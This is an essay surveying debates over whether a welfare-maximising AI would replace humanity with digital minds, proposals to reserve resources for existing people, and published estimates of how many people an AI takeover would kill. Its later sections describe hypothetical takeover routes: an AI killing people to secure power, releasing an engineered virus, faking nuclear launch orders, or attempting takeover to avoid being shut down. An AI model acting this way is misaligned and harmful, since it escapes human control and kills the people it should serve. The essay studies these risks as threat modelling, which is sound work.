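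In the discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a session of a reading group on the book, one commenter called it "profoundly uncaring/inhuman" to deny people their own galaxy. The commenter suggested that the universe may be infinite, in which case filling one more galaxy with hedonium wouldn't increase total welfare. Another commenter asked whether any finite action would matter in that case. This is a good objection because the same reasoning would make it pointless to save anybody's life.

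### Dividing resources with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom call a mind that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing a "super-beneficiary". The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require feeding us all to it. They compare three ways to divide the universe's resources, and say that the split in the last row would be about 99.99% as good as the utilitarian's favourite and at least 90% as good as the ordinary person's. The table checks these figures:

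| Share for people | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89% |

The utilitarian column assumes that super-beneficiaries get 120 times as much welfare from the same resources as people do. The last column assumes that people value each doubling of their resources equally, from the energy humanity uses now to the output of $10^{22}$ stars like the Sun. On that assumption, the 90% figure is only slightly too high. But if people could reach only the Sun, the split would give them about 70% of the possible gain, and someone who valued every galaxy equally would get only 0.01% of the possible gain.

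The split is much better for both people and utilitarians than tossing a coin for everything, since each side could then expect only about half of what it wanted. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that a total utilitarian doesn't care where or when welfare occurs. People could therefore keep the nearby resources while utilitarians mostly took distant galaxies.

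Making the split last would be harder. Once super-beneficiaries existed, a strict maximiser would want to give them people's 0.01% as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect people's share, and ensuring that these minds design their successors to want this too. Some would object to engineering minds to agree with an arrangement that favours somebody else. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results.

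People could also lose their share without anyone trying to maximise welfare. If a government paid every citizen an equal basic income and counted digital minds as citizens, those minds could copy themselves until each payment was enough to run a computer program but not to feed a person. If the government instead paid whoever would benefit most, it might fund a year of digital life rather than a day of human life. Digital minds could also outvote people. Shulman and Bostrom think limits on copying could be fair, because we would surely limit human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste.

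### The world destruction argument

Philosophers have long made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to minimise suffering. Painlessly killing everyone would end all the suffering on Earth, so the view seems to require it. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, has an equally serious problem.

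In the thought experiment Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on the planet, and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly greater. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world with no suffering. Traditional utilitarianism favours the killing in both cases.

The two theories can recommend different catastrophes, as some made-up numbers show:

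| What the agent does | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves people alone | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Kills and replaces them | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Kills them and replaces nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian agent would replace everyone, and a negative utilitarian agent would leave the world empty. Haggstrom says the traditional utilitarian would also choose the empty world if it discovered that every possible life contained more suffering than pleasure. He doesn't think we can rule this out just because most people say they are happy, since we may have evolved delusions about how well our lives are going.

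Utilitarians could reply that the killing isn't so objectionable if it leads to something much better. Knutsson answers that the most defensible killings prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and that creating extra happiness doesn't seem enough to justify such a serious act. Most people would probably agree, though few would accept his suggestion that killing everyone to prevent suffering is easier to defend.

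They could also reply that killing everyone would almost never produce the best results in practice. Other people would resist, and an AI built to replace humanity might fail or fill space with suffering. Knutsson accepts that a careful, peaceful approach to AI is plausibly best on utilitarian grounds. But he thinks an agent might someday be confident enough to go ahead, so these risks would do little to stop one that had already defeated its opponents.

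Another reply is that utilitarians get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the effects of each action. Knutsson points out that, under utilitarianism, killing everyone would still be right whenever it had the best results. Calculating also makes sense when the stakes are this high. Rules of thumb mainly help those who calculate badly, so a very capable agent would need them less than we do.

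Shulman, who isn't a utilitarian, discusses Knutsson's cases in richard_ngo's (2019) forum thread, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*. He thinks utilitarians should commit in advance to not harming people with other values, because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. He calls it "ludicrously monomaniacal" to refuse existing people one galaxy, or even one solar system, out of billions of galaxies.

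Knutsson asked about a dictator who had never made such a commitment and was so powerful that nobody else's wishes mattered. Shulman answered that even a dictator might be living in a simulation designed to test him, or might one day meet aliens. If we rule out both possibilities, he thinks everyone else has good reason to stop such a person from gaining power. That is a strong argument against building a strict welfare maximiser, but it wouldn't restrain one that already ruled the world.

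Wei Dai, another participant, imagined a version without coercion, in which almost all humans had become utilitarians and chose to die so that happier beings could take their place. One commenter found this much less repugnant because the people choosing to die wouldn't necessarily be harming anyone else. Much of the objection to replacement seems to be about force, although some people in this version never agreed to die.

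### Rights and the claims of existing people

If people have a right to life, producing more welfare elsewhere doesn't make it permissible to kill them. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many rights-based theories, you may give a super-beneficiary your own possessions but not somebody else's. An agent that respected both life and property couldn't take the farmland people live on, however much happiness it could produce there.

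Another view is that we have moral reason to make existing people happy, but not to create more happy people. On a strict version, an agent would have no reason to create digital minds, and would have a duty not to create them if doing so harmed existing people. But the strict version also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for reasons like this, and think a weaker version that gives existing people some extra weight may have wider appeal. If digital minds produced 120 times as much welfare from the same resources, that weight would have to be more than 120 to stop the agent from converting people. With Haggstrom's numbers, it would have to exceed $10^{21}$.

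Shulman and Bostrom point out that existing people could gain enormously by running as faster software. Even an agent that cared only about existing people's welfare might therefore upload everyone for their own good, including those who refused, unless it also had a rule requiring consent. It would also have no reason to bring about later generations, so humanity might end with the people now alive.

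The agent might also be unsure which moral theory was right. How much this would help people depends on how it handled the uncertainty. Suppose it was 99% sure that only existing people mattered and 1% sure that total welfare mattered. If it multiplied each theory's stakes by its probability, it would compare about 8 billion lives with 1% of $10^{47}$ lives, and would convert even the Milky Way. This comparison assumes that a life is worth the same on both theories, which many philosophers dispute.

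If the agent instead gave each theory a share of resources in proportion to its probability, people would be safe even if the agent was 99% sure that only total welfare counted. The remaining 1% would give them 200 million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing people than to give everything to super-beneficiaries. But an agent that was certain of its objective would give all the resources to that objective, and training could produce such an agent whether or not its objective was morally right.

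### Welcoming worthier successors

Some people would welcome being replaced by better minds. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, compares this to one generation making way for the next. He thinks that if we could create beings who were wiser, more peaceful and happier than us, we should let them replace us. He imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual, peaceful replacement in mind.

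In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander writes that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same worry more cautiously, asking whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The comparison is somewhat persuasive if the minds are as aware as we are and want to live as much as we do.

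Alexander could accept AI successors if they were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, and cared about things like art, science and philosophy. He doesn't expect AI to have these qualities by default. Hedonium might be conscious, but it would have no need for art or curiosity, and perhaps none for separate individuals. People who hope for worthy successors could therefore be as horrified by hedonium as anyone else.

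He also imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He thinks even Page would side with the humans, because rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is superior. He adds that aliens who wanted to kill us would be less superior than they thought. This second argument works against successors who do the killing themselves, but not against minds that a welfare maximiser created in our place, since they would have done nothing wrong. The stronger objection to the maximiser is that the people it killed had a right to live, however good their replacements were.

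### A sanctuary for everyone now alive

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post, proposes permanently reserving the Earth or the solar system for everyone now alive. It argues that people can't think clearly about whether digital minds would make the universe better if the answer might get them killed, and that guaranteeing their survival would let them consider the question with less of a "gun pointed at humanity's head".

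The post estimates that the reachable universe could contain a septillion ($10^{24}$) star systems. If choosing the wrong future would waste nearly everything, setting one system aside would be worthwhile even for a utilitarian, as long as it raised the chance of the right choice by more than one in a septillion. But a strict maximiser would have this reason to support the sanctuary only until people had chosen. After that, it would do better by converting the sanctuary too, so the guarantee would have to bind the agent whatever the effect on total welfare.

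*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes giving every living person the option of moving to a galaxy with no AGI except what is needed to enforce the ban. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people, and "fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself. Each person's choice should reflect what they would have wanted before any AGI influenced them. Those who moved would wake up on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible, and nothing outside the galaxy could affect them afterwards.

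This post rejects killing people and replacing them with others, however blissful, because each existing person has projects and ways of thinking that could grow into something unique. It names the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton among those who seem to accept replacement. It also considers a smaller request, that the ban last only 100 or 1,000 years.

The proposals differ enormously in size. On Ord's figures for reachable stars and galaxies, people would keep:

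| Proposal | Share of the total | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The solar system | $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-21}$ | 1 star |
| The Milky Way or an AGI-free galaxy | $5\times10^{-11}$ | 1 galaxy |
| A quadrillionth for each of 8 billion people | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 160,000 galaxies |
| 0.01% for humanity | $10^{-4}$ | 2 million galaxies |
| 10% for humanity | $10^{-1}$ | 2 billion galaxies |

Bostrom and Shulman think one could plausibly defend the shares in the third and fifth rows as minimums, though they consider the case for 10% weaker.

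A larger sanctuary gives people more room to harm each other. In the AGI-free galaxy, outsiders could not intervene even if the inhabitants ran a vast torture operation. An agent that cared about welfare would have a serious reason to object, since a galaxy could contain far more suffering than the Earth ever has. Letting outsiders stop torture would answer that objection, but the inhabitants would then depend on the outsiders' judgement about what else was bad enough to stop.

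## Estimates of how many people would die

Several participants in these debates have given numerical estimates of how many people would die. Most of these estimates assume that AI systems have seized power and don't address how likely that is.

### Deaths during the takeover

Many people could die before the agent converted anything, because killing them might help it take over. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of people. A very powerful AI could disarm everyone and then ignore them, while one only slightly ahead of humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. The weaker AI might also control only part of the world at first, and kill people to keep it. Christiano adds in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threat.

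Slight concern for people would do little to protect them at this stage, because an agent that cared only that much would still kill everyone if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than about a billionth.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought an engineered virus, released once robots could run the economy, was by far the most plausible route to extinction. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed works best for the plotters. Others objected that coup leaders want people to rule and countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. This weakens the comparison with coups, but Greenblatt also made the better argument that mass killing provokes a response. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains power gradually. Killing many people early would have risked its plans, and by the time it does kill them, their deaths hardly improve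 its chances. An AI might also want human allies for a while.

Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders, provided it had enough robots and factories to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion people dying directly.

Deaths from failed takeover attempts add to the total if a later attempt succeeds. With many rogue AIs in different situations, it becomes more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic. A respondent to *quick polls on agi doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, pointed out that a model might try to seize power even with poor odds, because developers usually shut models down before long. If four failed attempts each killed 2% of the people then alive, about 8% of humanity would be dead before a successful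 fifth attempt began. Estimates conditional on a takeover leave out deaths from failed attempts in cases where people keep control.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least slight concern for people, either because it cares about them or because outsiders would give it something in return for sparing them. In about 20% of those cases, he expects this concern not to be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing rivals or never acts on such a small priority. That leaves a $0.85\times0.80=68\%$ chance that the concern is enough, which he rounds to 70%.

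He also sees a 30% chance that the AI's concern is much stronger, enough that it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. This cuts the 20% to about 15% and raises the chance that people are safe to 72%. The AI might also not want to expand quickly, so his final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

He puts extinction from expansion at 15% without deriving the figure. It matches the chance that the AI has no concern for people at all, in which case he thinks everyone would die. Deaths in the other 10% of cases add about 7 percentage points to the share of people he expects to die, and smaller losses in the remaining 75% add about 7 more. His other two causes are an active wish to kill people (or to do something to them that is as bad) and the takeover itself:

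| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 29% |
| Active wish to kill | 4% | 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |

The last row applies only where expansion doesn't cause extinction. For the second row, Greenblatt gives an 8% chance of many deaths, which includes the 4% chance of extinction, but no expected share. The 7% figure is based on the assumption that about three-quarters of people die in the cases that fall short of extinction.

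The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or 22% if the causes are independent and can therefore overlap. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. The shares of people killed can't simply be added, because nobody dies twice. If the causes are independent, the share who survive all three is

$$0.71\times0.93\times0.75\approx0.50,$$

so about half of humanity dies. Greenblatt gets the same answer by another route, adding the 25% chance of extinction to the 35% of people he expects to die in the other 75% of cases. His figures are therefore consistent, but they depend on how far the causes overlap. If the same people would have died from several causes, the total could be as low as 36%. With no overlap at all, it would be 57%.

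Doubling each of his figures in turn gives an idea of which ones matter most:

| Figure doubled | Expected share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 22% |
| Chance that the AI has no concern for people | 59% | 36% |
| Chance that slight concern isn't enough | 55% | 22% |
| Active wish to kill | 54% | 26% |
| Deaths and extinction from the takeover itself | 67% | 27% |

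Deaths during the takeover have the largest effect on the expected death toll, while the AI's lack of concern for people has the largest effect on the chance of extinction. People disagree far more about how likely concern is. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader gave only about 1% to the AI itself caring about people, reasoning that developers skilled enough to achieve this would probably have prevented the takeover. Most of the rest came from possible trade with aliens. If Greenblatt's other figures stay the same, the reader's range implies that 91% to 94% of people would die.

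Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the discussion of his notes. He put the chance that the AI would care enough on its own at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it a sufficient reason at about 75%, provided it cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. If these were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one held, which is close to his original figure. He thinks they are correlated, which lowers the combined chance.

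He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. He gave no new total. If the extinction figure refers to expansion alone and his other figures are unchanged, about 57% of people would die and the overall chance of extinction would be nearly a third.

### Christiano's estimate

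Christiano thinks an AI takeover is "reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths", with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. He has separately guessed a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, which implies about a 50% chance that most people die if a takeover happens.

He lists four causes of death but gives no separate probabilities for them. He puts war between powerful AI systems first, followed by weak AI systems that kill people while taking over, and then AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than the fourth, in which an AI that doesn't care about people at all kills them incidentally for resources.

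If Christiano is right about this ranking, preventing wars between AIs could save more people than making a victorious AI slightly kinder. Greenblatt attributes more deaths to expansion than to the takeover, but this is partly a difference in classification, because he counts deaths from an industrial race between AIs as deaths from expansion.

### A higher estimate

A critic of Greenblatt's estimate, writing in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover. The critic thinks it is unlikely that half of humanity would die and half survive, and draws a comparison with airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. Human defences might fail in a similar way. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can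 protect civilians until it loses.

This is a good argument for expecting extreme outcomes, but it doesn't by itself justify a higher expected death toll. A 50% chance that everybody dies and a certainty that half of them die both give an expected toll of 50%. The critic's two other arguments support a higher toll more directly. First, people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and an AI that might otherwise have spared them could exterminate them to end the threat. Second, a rogue AI might be irrational, since today's models often defy people after lapsing into a confused or malicious persona. Such an AI could kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

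The argument about resistance is weaker on Greenblatt's definition, because by the time a takeover is complete, the AI has effectively all the power and could probably move people into shelters by force. Resistance is a better reason to expect more deaths before that point.

The critic's 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. The critic expects superintelligence to lead to one of three outcomes:

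| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people killed | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people killed | 63% |

The critic doesn't show how these numbers lead to 89%, but the figure follows if the first two rows are the only takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second: $(29+4)/37\approx89\%$. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row were such takeovers, the expected death toll from a takeover would fall to about 70% of humanity.

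### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that they don't mean the title to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. But they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, which they expect would happen because it consumed the Earth for resources.

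*Resources for Chapter 5*, also on the book's website, gives two central reasons: an AI would have little use for people, because they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and it is unlikely to care about them even a small amount.

Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the AI had no reason to spare them. He disagrees with the book mainly about how often an AI would have such a reason. His calculation would give expected deaths of 99% only if the chance of slight concern fell from 85% to less than 2%, including any concern that came from trade. Near-certainty that almost everyone would die therefore requires strong confidence about both the values of future AIs and the behaviour of distant civilisations.

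Soares seems less confident on some points than the book's title suggests. In the discussion of his essay, he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he expects the plausible ways for humanity to continue to involve something he would count as death, such as the destruction of everyone's bodies. His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore partly about what counts as death and partly factual, since he also thinks it unlikely that an AI would merely confine people to the solar system.

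### Surveys

Respondents to the Effective Altruism Forum poll estimated how likely mass loss of life was if developers built artificial general intelligence, whether or not there was a takeover. The median of 12 answers was 15%. The median chance that people would lose control without mass loss of life was also 15%, although the poll's later questions got only five to seven answers.

The medians come from different questions, so they can't be combined to show that half of all takeovers would involve mass death. One respondent gave 15% for mass death and 60% for a loss of control without it, which would make mass death the result in only a fifth of takeovers. People can also die in large numbers without an AI taking over. The respondents were readers who chose to answer the poll, and there were too few of them to represent any wider group.

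### How much weight the numbers can bear

These estimates are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover and there is no record to check them against. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and was sorry that the site's editors featured them instead of something better. In an earlier discussion, he gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people. He lowered this to about a third after thinking a bit more, and later to 20%. Christiano says he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

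The figures also measure different things. Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people killed, while Christiano's is the chance that billions die. Greenblatt's earlier estimate didn't count people whose brains an AI froze and later revived, whereas his 2025 definition counts some uploads as deaths. The critic puts the survival of a small remnant in the same category as extinction. The meaning of "doom" was similarly unclear in the Forum poll, where about 80% of 21 respondents didn't apply the word to a future in which people lost control but stayed alive.

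Greenblatt thinks the exact death toll should rarely change what anyone does. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at 22%. Expected deaths would then be 11% of humanity if a takeover killed half of all people, and about 20% if it killed nine-tenths. Few people would accept the first risk and reject the second. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. He also cares about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover could prevent without killing anyone.

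The estimated death toll matters more to someone choosing between ways to help. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeovers even if an AI eventually took over. Such measures are worth more if many of the people they saved would then survive the AI's expansion.

Others think the public deserves an accurate answer even if it wouldn't change policy. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would be deceptive if the speaker didn't believe it. The commenter compared this to climate campaigners claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anybody. He pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife warn their friends of deadly dangers without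 mentioning the afterlife.

Greenblatt accepts that someone who thinks extinction is more than 75% likely can fairly say that a takeover will kill everyone, but he doubts that Soares and Yudkowsky have justified such a high figure. Another participant in these debates worried instead that people told a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone might assume the other 50% is good news, when it includes futures in which billions die or the survivors permanently lose control.
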